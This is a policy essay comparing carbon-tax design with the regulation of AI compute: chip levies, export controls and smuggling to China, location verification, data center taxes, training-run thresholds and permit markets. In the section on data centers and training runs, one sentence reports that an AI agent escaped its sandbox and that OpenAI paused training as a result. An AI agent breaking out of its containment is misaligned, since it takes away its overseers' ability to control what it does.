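Unlike with fuel, a large share of AI computing would count as harmless under most proposals, though how much depends on what the law forbids. Final training runs take up only a minority of OpenAI's computing, so if a law restricted only the largest runs, most of the company's computing would qualify for a refund. So would nearly all the computing of companies that train no large models.

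Suppose 95% of computing is harmless and a levy on chips raises $100 billion. The government would have to pay back $95 billion, and it would need evidence from every company that claimed a refund. Chip factories are easy to supervise because there are few, but the claims would come from data centers and their many thousands of customers.

Mistakes would also be more common. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 blocks of computing, of which 100 are dangerous, and judge 95% of each kind correctly. They would catch 95 of the dangerous blocks and miss five. They would also refuse refunds for 495 harmless blocks, so about five out of every six refusals would be wrong. Inspectors could approve more of the harmless claims, but only by missing more of the dangerous ones.

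Metcalf and Weisbach could give feedstock makers an average credit because a ton of carbon does the same damage whichever factory releases it, so overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel out. An average refund for computing would not work the same way. If the government returned 95% of the levy to everyone, a developer training a prohibited system would get the refund too, and the levy would become a smaller charge on all chips. To treat that developer differently, inspectors would have to know what each company was running, which an early duty was supposed to make unnecessary.

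## Step three: follow chips after they leave the factory

Once a refiner has paid the tax on a gallon of gasoline, the government has no reason to track that gallon. Wholesalers can resell it, and the driver who buys it can burn it or store it. None of this changes what anyone owes, because the tax is the same for every buyer.

An export control on AI chips is an end-use rule, so a lawful first sale does much less to ensure compliance. American law lets Nvidia sell its best chips to a Japanese cloud company but not to a Chinese one. A lawful sale to Japan today doesn't stop somebody from shipping the same chip to China next month. The government must either track the chip through every later sale or accept not knowing where it goes after the first buyer.

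Small errors add up along the way. Suppose a chip changes hands five times between the designer and the final user, and each seller judges the next buyer correctly 98% of the time. Then

share of chips that stay with permitted buyers = 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90

Out of a million chips, about 96,000 would go to buyers the law was meant to exclude. This estimate is optimistic because it is based on random errors, whereas smugglers look for the seller who checks least. A fuel tax that the refiner pays, by contrast, does not depend on later sales.

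### A levy on chips sold to China

The United States also imposes a charge on some chip sales to China, but it still has to choose the buyers. In January 2026 the government began case-by-case review of applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor one generation behind the current Blackwell line. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement includes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China.

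TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so shipping it through the United States is a detour. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips took this route so that the government could collect the tariff. The charge probably falls on the import because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold to China, which raised the same doubt about taxing exports.

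The tariff is about as simple to collect as Metcalf and Weisbach could wish, with one main seller and an obvious moment to charge it. But it isn't uniform, because it depends on where the chip is going. No tariff is due on an H200 shipped straight from Taiwan to Japan. Paying the tariff also doesn't give a seller the right to supply just any customer in China. Reuters reports that Washington approved ten Chinese customers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Who may have the chips depends on the license. The tariff only raises money from the sales that the license allows, and smugglers avoid both.

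The tariff has not raised much. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the export control official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the tariff applied to the full price of all of them, it brought in about $600 million. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. Washington still allows such sales case by case, but for now the tariff applies to almost no chips.

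Beijing also contributed to this by restricting H200 imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either some of the chips came from other sales or one of the figures is wrong.

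### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die, a single piece of patterned silicon, that TSMC had made. The die matched one TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the list of companies that need a license to receive American technology.

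Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two dies, so two million would be enough for about a million processors, minus any lost in packaging. Kessler estimated that Huawei's own output in 2025 would be at most 200,000 chips, so a million processors would equal about five years of production at that rate.

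TSMC had no easy way to foresee that the dies would reach Huawei, because a fab ships finished dies wherever the designer asks. The case resembles the "daisy chains" of dummy companies in the diesel trade. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A state that lost diesel tax could at least try to recover the money, but a fine of any size would leave the dies with Huawei.

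### What the foundry rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule. (A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs.) The rule put duties on both fabs and packagers, and it reversed the burden of proof. A fab must presume that any advanced logic chip, roughly one made with a 16-nanometer process or a finer one, is a restricted AI processor. As first issued, the rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

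- The government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer has "authorized" status, a provisional standing for companies based in Taiwan and other partner countries.
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager that the government has approved does the work and confirms the count. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises in later years.

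Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the processor in a good phone has around 20 billion, so the limit separates most phone chips from most AI chips. The packager matters because the count applies to the finished product. A fab can make several dies that are each under the limit, and a packager can then join them into an AI processor that exceeds it.

The transistor count is the closest equivalent in chip law to the carbon content of fuel. A fab can calculate it from the die area and the density of its process, without knowing anything about the customer. But the count only determines which chips need a closer look. For a large chip, the fab must still rely on who the designer is, and the rule requires it to collect identity forms from authorized designers and report those sales to the Bureau. TSMC has around 500 customers, so one regulated fab can have hundreds of relationships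 to check, and a simple count of regulated firms leaves out that work.

The rule is still in force and is now stricter. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), changes that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrow the options for fabs and packagers when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The government is relying more on the designer's identity and less on the transistor count. This makes a repeat of the Sophgo case less likely, but it does not address cases where an approved designer sells a chip to an honest distributor, whose customer then resells it.

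### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a reliable figure for chip smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research group, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade leaves few records, and the estimate describes the market as it was two years ago.

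Prosecutions give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, if the allegations hold up. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet summarizing a report by NBC. Nvidia's data center business sells that much in little more than two days, but if a server with eight processors costs $300,000, $2.5 billion buys about 67,000 processors. That is enough for six clusters of the smallest size that may be able to train a frontier model, according to *The Closing Window*.

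As with false refund claims, a failure rate a tax office could tolerate may be too high for chip controls. If 2% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents escaped control, that would be 400,000. They would be much less useful scattered among hundreds of buyers than in one place, but a determined state might be able to gather enough for a large training run.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that the chips were reaching China this way. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times,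 *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

Both of Huang's claims could be true, and together they illustrate the weakness of a duty that ends with the first sale. A company can obey a rule about its own customers while those customers resell its products to others. The claims could also be convenient for Nvidia, which earns money on every chip, wherever it ends up. Senators from both parties doubted that Nvidia had done enough.

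Some of the evidence cited for chip smuggling may not show smuggling. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, but Dan Fisher-Owens, an export attorney, says the training may have happened in data centers outside China. A Chinese developer can rent a chip in another country and use it without moving it across a border.

### Checking where a chip is

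The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they have been diverted. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and location checks by signal.

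A signal check relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. A computer at a known place sends a challenge to the chip and times the reply. In optical fiber a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, so owners should accept it more readily than most kinds of monitoring. The check only works if the right chip responds, so the chip has to be able to prove its identity.

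Accounts differ on whether industry considers this practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying privately something like "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) includes his account, relayed from a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology, and their letter acknowledged that they would benefit.

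Recent developments have favored the bill's sponsors. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia will require younger cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for government audits. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, though it had not as of December 4.

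How much the bill would achieve depends on the mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. The bill as the committee passed it requires only "periodic" audits.

Even a perfect location check would not detect remote use. At the hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips may be at their declared locations. The November rule therefore added a license requirement for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil,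 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. In 2022 the control depended mainly on where a chip went, but it now also depends on who uses the chip, which a fab is in no position to know.

### Production outside the rule

Everything so far concerns chips that a government regulates and then loses track of. A government also has to worry about chips it never regulated. Mansur treats this as part of the choice of stage, because firms outside a law do not respond equally strongly at every point in the supply chain. In Mansur's model, regulating a stage raises the price of what that stage sells. Buyers cut back, but unregulated producers see a better price and make more. The damage this adds is

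damage from leakage = carbon price × emissions per unit × (outside output with the rule − outside output without it)

All else equal, the best stage is the one where outside supply responds least to price.

An invented example shows how much it matters how producers outside a chip rule respond to higher prices. Suppose they make the equivalent of a million H100s a year, and the rule raises the world price of AI chips by 20%. They would make 40,000 more H100-equivalents a year if their output grew by 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, and 400,000 more if it grew by 2%.

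For AI, the most important outside producer is China's own chip industry, and under Mansur's test this is a reason to place the duty far upstream. A new data center needs a building, power and chips, which investors in many countries can supply within a year or two. A new advanced fab takes longer and depends on tools that few companies make. Only one company supplies the most advanced lithography machines, and others couldn't supply many in the short run even if the price rose.

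The MATCH Act, another of the export bills, would limit this response. According to Faisal, it would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. A Chinese fab with fewer tools, or with tools it can't repair, can expand less when chip prices rise. The bill would therefore reduce leakage from a rule on chips, as well as being a rule in its own right. ASML would bear much of the cost, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

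This advantage may shrink over time. Keeping foreign tools out of China also guarantees Chinese companies a market for their own tools, so a supply that hardly responds in the first year may respond strongly by the tenth. Mansur's formula compares output with and without a rule, and the result depends on how long after the rule takes effect one measures output.

Leakage is only the part of China's growth that the rule causes. While Washington was allowing some H200 sales, Beijing refused most of the deliveries. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia. A government with that aim will expand production whether or not others limit theirs. The leakage from any new rule is therefore smaller than China's total growth, but all of that growth still adds to the world's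 computing power, which is a problem for anyone trying to slow its increase.

Mansur also describes reshuffling, in which companies keep producing the same things and change only who receives them. If a state charged its electricity retailers for the carbon in their power, generators could send the clean power there and the dirty power elsewhere, and emissions would stay the same. Something similar could happen under the November rule. Suppose a cloud company has one data center with American chips and another with Huawei chips, and serves Chinese and other customers from both. It could move its Chinese customers to the Huawei site and everyone else to the American one. It would then comply fully, and its Chinese customers might have as much computing as before, though on less efficient chips.

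### How trade changes the choice of stage

Weisbach's work with Metcalf rested on the principle that a tax has the same effect wherever in the supply chain the government collects it. Weisbach has since shown that this fails when countries trade and only some of them impose the tax. Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*. A tax on people who burn fuel reduces their demand, which lowers the world price, so people in other countries burn more. A tax on companies that extract fuel reduces supply, which raises the world price, so companies in other countries extract more.

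Their solution is to use both and let the price effects partly cancel. In the simplest version of their model, the two rates should add up to the full damage from a ton of carbon, in the proportion

tax on extraction / tax on use = response of foreign use to price / response of foreign extraction to price

Suppose a ton of emissions does $60 of damage. When the world price rises by $1, foreigners use 2 million tons less and extract 1 million tons more. The formula puts $40 on extraction and $20 on use. To collect these amounts, a government could charge its own extractors $60, charge $20 on imported fuel and refund $20 on exported fuel. American carbon tax bills would instead refund the whole charge on exported fuel, which leaves no charge on its extraction. Weisbach and colleagues regard this as a costly mistake that would be very easy to fix.

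A duty on fabs resembles the tax on extraction, and a duty on data centers resembles the tax on use. If the United States and its allies limited what their fabs could make, chips would become scarcer everywhere and Chinese producers would have more reason to expand. If the United States alone limited its data centers, the chips Americans could no longer install would go to buyers abroad.

The second kind of leakage could be nearly complete as long as demand exceeds what the fabs can produce. When analysts asked about the lost Chinese business, Kress said Nvidia's total revenue wouldn't suffer because it had a backlog of orders for newer chips. When a company with a backlog loses a buyer, it sells to the next one in line. A limit on data centers in one country would then change where the chips are, and perhaps what people use them for, but would do little to reduce their number.

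The formula also suggests how the balance should change. While a lack of chipmaking tools holds back Chinese production, foreign supply responds weakly, so most of the duty belongs on the fabs. As that production becomes more responsive, more of the duty should move downstream. The direction of this change is more reliable than any number the formula would produce. No one could calculate the actual proportions for chips, because the model assumes a single world price and a foreign government that does nothing, whereas export controls have split the chip market and Beijing has responded actively.

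Weisbach and colleagues also recommend that the agreement include the countries whose supply responds most strongly, because their absence does the most harm. In their simulations, a tax on extraction and production worked almost as well as more elaborate systems when foreign supply was unresponsive, and much worse when it was responsive. For chips, that country is China, which is quickly building a separate supply chain. An agreement that covered Chinese fabs would reduce leakage more than one that added a dozen countries with no advanced fabs.

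The alternative for carbon is to tax the emissions embodied in imported goods, which the four researchers expect to be complex and expensive. Taxing fuel at the border is simpler. Similarly, in AI, customs officers can count imported processors, but a model trained abroad arrives as a file or a network service, and nothing about it reliably shows how much computing went into it or whose chips trained it.

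### Chips already in use

A factory rule will never apply to a chip made the day before the rule starts, and that chip can run for years. Gasoline, by contrast, is burned once, and tanks and depots hold only a few weeks' supply. If a government taxes refineries from January, nearly all the gasoline on the road will have been taxed by spring. Lawmakers sometimes tax the stored fuel too, through a floor-stocks tax, which is a one-time charge on fuel that dealers have in storage on the day a tax begins.

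The more tightly the rule limits new chips, the larger the share of the world's computing power that escapes it, because chips made before the rule make up more of the total. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents on the day the rule begins. If the total kept doubling every year, it would reach 80 million after two years, and the older chips would make up 25% of it. If the rule held new production to 2 million a year, the total would be 24 million after two years, and the older chips would make up 83%.

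Scarcity would also make old chips more valuable. Fischer and colleagues objected to regulating car makers partly because people would keep old cars longer, and the same applies to chips. Chips fail, and newer designs make them uneconomic to run, but owners who can't buy replacements have good reason to keep using them. The largest owners' holdings of AI chips would rise in value, so any support from them for strict limits on production could be partly self-interested.

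In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett concludes that it is "considerably easier" to track new production than chips that companies have already sold and distributed. He points out that new chips come from a few fabs, so inspectors know where to look, while old chips may have no reliable paper trail. Smuggled chips in particular may be missing from the financial and shipping records that investigators would use to find them.

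A government may know which chips its military data centers contain but refuse to let foreigners count them. For an agreement between rivals, that is nearly as bad as not knowing, because each side has to convince the other that no large stock is missing from its declaration. Governments that expect a future limit might also stockpile chips beforehand, so a long public debate about a factory rule could increase the number of chips the rule would miss.

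Barnett is somewhat reassured that relatively few large data centers now hold the vast majority of chips, weighted by performance. However, the large sites on Epoch AI's incomplete list held less than half of the world's AI compute. Even a high share in known places would not guarantee safety. If inspectors could visit the buildings that held 95% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other million would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

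A government could require owners of existing chips to register them, the counterpart of a floor-stocks tax, or to gather them in monitored data centers. It could also pay for old chips, much as Metcalf and Weisbach would have paid for refrigerant that predated their tax. Honest owners would be the first to comply with any of these measures. The Chip Security Act would help only a little, because the committee's text applies the requirement to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. A chip that was exported before the deadline and stays where it is would apparently need no check.

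Every chip starts in the easy group and moves to the hard one when it ships, so waiting makes limits harder to impose, even if a government hasn't yet decided whether it wants them. Barnett thinks wide dispersal might be effectively irreversible. Governments could require fabs and packagers to start recording each processor and its first buyer now, because no one can create those records for chips that have already shipped. The requirement wouldn't limit anyone's production, and it would give a later government a place to start looking.

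## Step four: see what duties on data centers and training runs can do

A limit on new chips would not affect the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use. A chip factory cannot halt work on those chips, but the companies that run them can act the same day, because a cloud company can cut off a customer and a developer can halt a training run. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

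These companies can also tell one use from another more easily than a factory can. But some duties on them don't rely on that ability, including the simplest one, a tax on data centers.

### A tax on data center revenue

In August 2026, the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, proposed such a tax. Their *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would tax an operator's gross receipts, meaning all its income before costs, at "a low single-digit rate" and end several tax breaks for new data centers. The money would go mainly to workers and communities that AI harms. The staff do not expect the tax to stop construction. They say the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, will spend about $700 billion on it this year.

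The law would first have to define a data center. The staff start with any facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. Because that definition is very broad, they would exclude internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler. None of these exclusions separates AI from other computing, so a site that stores bank records would pay the same rate as one that trains frontier models. That is reasonable for a tax meant to raise money, but the tax gives nobody a reason to choose a safer use.

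The tax would reach chips already installed, with some relief for older ones. If 20% of a site's assets, measured by original cost, dated from before 2024, its tax would fall by 20%. The largest companies would get no such relief.

The bill would go to whoever operates the site and can sell its services, even if someone else owns the building. But some operators sell nothing. Google runs its own models on its own chips, so there may be no sale to tax. A company could also sell computing to a firm it partly owns at an artificially low price. The staff would therefore set a minimum, calculated roughly as

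deemed receipts = (a share of asset costs + yearly expenses) × (1 + profit markup)

and tax whichever is greater, the deemed receipts or the actual ones. Suppose the law counts $1 billion a year of a site's asset costs, the site spends $300 million on rent, wages and electricity, and the markup is 20%. Its deemed receipts are $1.56 billion. If the operator reported sales of only $600 million to a sister company, a 3% tax would collect about $47 million instead of $18 million.

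The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion worth of equipment. It would also apply to any site that does more than half its work for one very large customer, such as a company that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services. The second test matters because leading AI developers rent most of their chips.

The plan is weakest on foreign data centers. The staff write only that those serving Americans need "further consideration", and that obstacles other than tax may keep companies from moving abroad. They are firmer about data centers in orbit, which would owe tax on services to American customers. If an orbital operator claimed to be foreign, its American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments. Withholding could also work for a data center in Canada, although the staff do not propose it.

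Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects that a tax on revenue ignores whether a firm can afford it. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, takes a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. A 3% tax would cost it $6.6 million, or a fifth of its $33 million profit. In general,

tax as a share of profit = tax rate / profit margin

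so a site with a 10% margin would lose 30% of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes already take an estimated 80% of the model firm's profit, the new tax would take the rest.

The calculation assumes the operator cannot raise its prices. While demand for computing exceeds supply, many operators could probably pass a 3% tax on to customers, and their profits would barely change. Operators with long fixed-price contracts could not. Michel is right that the burden would be heaviest where margins are thin, and it could fall on independent operators rather than the hyperscalers the staff have in mind.

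### Customer checks at cloud companies

A cloud company can refuse a particular customer, which a tax cannot do, but it has to know who the customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

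The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the later one, which dealt with AI, in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. He left in place the 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, but that order directs the department to write a rule and does not bind cloud companies until the rule exists.

Export controls have since added a narrower duty, the November 2026 license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. To comply, an operator must find out where its customers and their parent companies are based, but not what they are computing.

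Cloud companies could report more than that. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper mainly about taxing AI, point out that the largest ones already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the work looks like training or inference. A large training run stands out in such records, as a simple calculation shows:

total operations = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds

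If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California law, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, and few customers place an order of that size.

A customer who wanted to hide the run could split it among ten cloud companies, each of which would see 10,000 chips in use and only 10^25 operations. Training across distant sites is technically harder, but the run would not trigger a reporting rule that applied to each provider separately. Regulators would need either a lower reporting threshold or the power to combine records from different companies. They would also need to identify the real customers behind resellers and shell companies, which is difficult for chip sellers too.

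Still, renting computing power to the wrong customer is easier to correct than selling them hardware. A cloud company that discovers a false name can close the account, and the customer keeps no hardware. But the customer may keep a finished model, so the company has to discover the false name before the training run ends. Identity checks also don't work for a developer that owns its data center, because it would be checking itself.

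### Thresholds for training runs

Three laws put duties on developers, and the size of the training run determines which developers they cover. The table gives their main requirements.

| Law | Training threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
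| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

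None of these laws requires a license before training begins. They use size to screen for developers whose models deserve attention, much as the foundry rule uses transistor count to identify chips that need a closer look. The European law allows for errors in this screen. A developer can argue that its model is harmless even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as risky or change the threshold.

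The obvious way to avoid a threshold is to split one big run into two smaller ones, and lawmakers anticipated this. European law counts the computing used for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), for making artificial training data and for later adjustments. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by labeling parts of one run as separate runs.

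Splitting the work between companies is more promising. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could add almost 10^25 more, about as much as the threshold, without becoming the developer of a new model. The original developer would keep its duties but may know little about the modification.

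Some training after pretraining improves a model a great deal for the compute it uses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a broad measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A law that counts every training operation can still miss such a gain if the extra training leaves the total below the threshold. It will also miss gains from letting a finished model work longer on each question, because that is inference.

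Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A developer that planned a run 5% above the threshold could escape all the duties by making the run slightly smaller. A carbon tax doesn't have this problem, because a firm that emits 5% less saves only 5% of its tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, call such size limits "brittle" and expect firms to restructure around them.

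Gaps in the counting rules matter more when the duties above the compute threshold are stricter. The present duties cost a large developer little compared with a frontier training run, so few would weaken an important model to avoid them. If the law banned runs above the threshold, developers would gain much more from exploiting any gap.

### Permits weighted by risk

Instead of a line that each developer must stay below, a government could limit the total. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap-and-trade system for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count, fix the total computing available for them over a period and auction permits that developers could trade. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run:

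permits needed = computing used × risk multiplier

For example, a run of 100 units would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. At $1 million a permit, the lower multiplier would save the developer $70 million, which would be a reason to spend money on safety. A levy on chips cannot offer this reward, because the manufacturer does not know what safeguards the eventual user has.

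The multiplier, which independent evaluators would inform, is the hardest part of the plan because a developer needs its permits before training, but evaluators can't test the model properly until afterward. Before then, they would have to rely on the company's earlier models and its promises. A government could settle the number of permits owed after testing, as carbon markets do when firms hand in permits for last year's emissions. But a dangerous model would already exist by then, and requiring more permits would not remove it.

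The multiplier also loosens the cap. If the regulator issued 1,000 permits and every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, developers could use 1,250 units of computing in total. That is the intended result if the safeguards reduce the danger. If evaluators have been too generous, the total grows without a matching reduction in danger, just as total emissions grow when a government awards carbon credits for reductions that did not happen.

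If permits could be traded, they would go to the companies willing to pay the most, which may not be the safest. Because only a few developers can train at the frontier, one of them could also buy permits to keep them from a rival. A regulator could limit how many permits each company holds, but this would make the market less useful.

Christoph acknowledges several difficulties, including deciding which runs are high-stakes and stopping developers from splitting up their work to stay below thresholds. He would rely on random audits and rising penalties to make cheating more expensive than compliance. This could deter a company that wants to stay in business, but it would do less to deter a government that valued a secret model more than any fine.

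### Permits for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a cap on inference only, because they think a cap on training would be unrealistic and would harm research. They want to reduce AI's electricity use and help smaller companies compete. A government would give companies free permits for the power their inference uses, and companies that computed more efficiently could sell their spare permits.

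The permits are free because Bornstein and Bedi fear "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying. Each company's allocation would follow the method that many carbon markets use:

permits = amount of computing × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the electricity a reasonably efficient company uses per operation, and the assistance factor lets the government give some companies more or less.

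Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under their system. In their model, a company weighs the benefit of better performance against the cost of computing, and chooses

computing without permits = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

computing with permits = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit to perform it, and k describes how performance improves with more computing. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company cuts its computing in half.

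The proof treats the number of free permits as fixed, but under the benchmark it grows with the company's computing. A company that expects more permits for more work faces a lower true cost:

true cost of one more operation = a + b × (1 − r)

Here r is the share of an operation that the free permits cover. If r is 0.9, the true cost in the example is 1.3 instead of 4, and the company reduces its computing by about 12%, not 50%. If r is 1, it doesn't reduce its computing at all. Bornstein and Bedi suggest basing permits on a two-year average, so extra work would earn permits only later, and in practice the free permits would lower the true cost somewhat less than this.

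The system would still reward companies for using less electricity per operation, which is one of its purposes. But it would not cap total computing, so it is of little use to a government that wants to slow AI. Bornstein and Bedi hold up the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found more efficient methods while export controls limited its access to chips, as an example of what scarcity can achieve. Efficient methods reduce electricity costs, but they also make it easier to build a powerful model with few chips.

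### Tokens, computing time or electricity

A tax is simpler to run than a permit market, but lawmakers must choose what to tax. AI companies usually charge customers by the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on these sales. They would exempt sales to businesses to the extent that the AI is an input to something else. Exempting inputs is standard advice for a consumption tax, but it fits awkwardly with their concern about lost wages, because AI that a company buys to replace its staff would be exempt as an input.

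The provider counts the tokens, so it could report too few. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, and some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's inner workings. They acknowledge that only the last of these methods works today. A company that downloaded an open model and ran it on its own chips would escape the checks, because no cloud company would be involved.

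Some of this may be unnecessary, because a tax set as a percentage of the price needs a record of what customers paid, and tax offices already audit sales. Token counts would matter more if the government charged a fixed amount per token.

The form of the tax also affects how well its revenue holds up as algorithms improve. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations for this reason. If a company halves the operations needed to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations raises half as much, though the same text can replace the same human work. A fixed charge per token would still raise the same amount, but a percentage tax would raise less if competition forced the company to pass on its savings in lower prices.

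Faivre and Cen compare tokens with other possible tax bases. The table adds the Senate staff's choice, data center receipts.

| What the government taxes | Training covered? | Inference covered? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | No | Yes | Companies can run models in-house |
| Purchases of computing time | Yes | Yes | Companies can build their own data centers |
| Electricity and water at data centers | Yes | Yes | Other computing pays too |
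| Data center receipts | Yes | Yes | Internal use needs an estimated price |

Faivre and Cen describe the tax on computing time as moving "upstream" from the token tax. It falls at the data center, which is upstream of the chatbot but well downstream of the chip factory. They would close the main gap by also taxing internal use, which would require a fixed charge per unit because a company's internal use has no price to tax.

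Electricity is the easiest of these to measure, since utilities already meter it. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Such a tax suits a government worried about power lines and household bills. But electricity use is a poor measure of AI capability, because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

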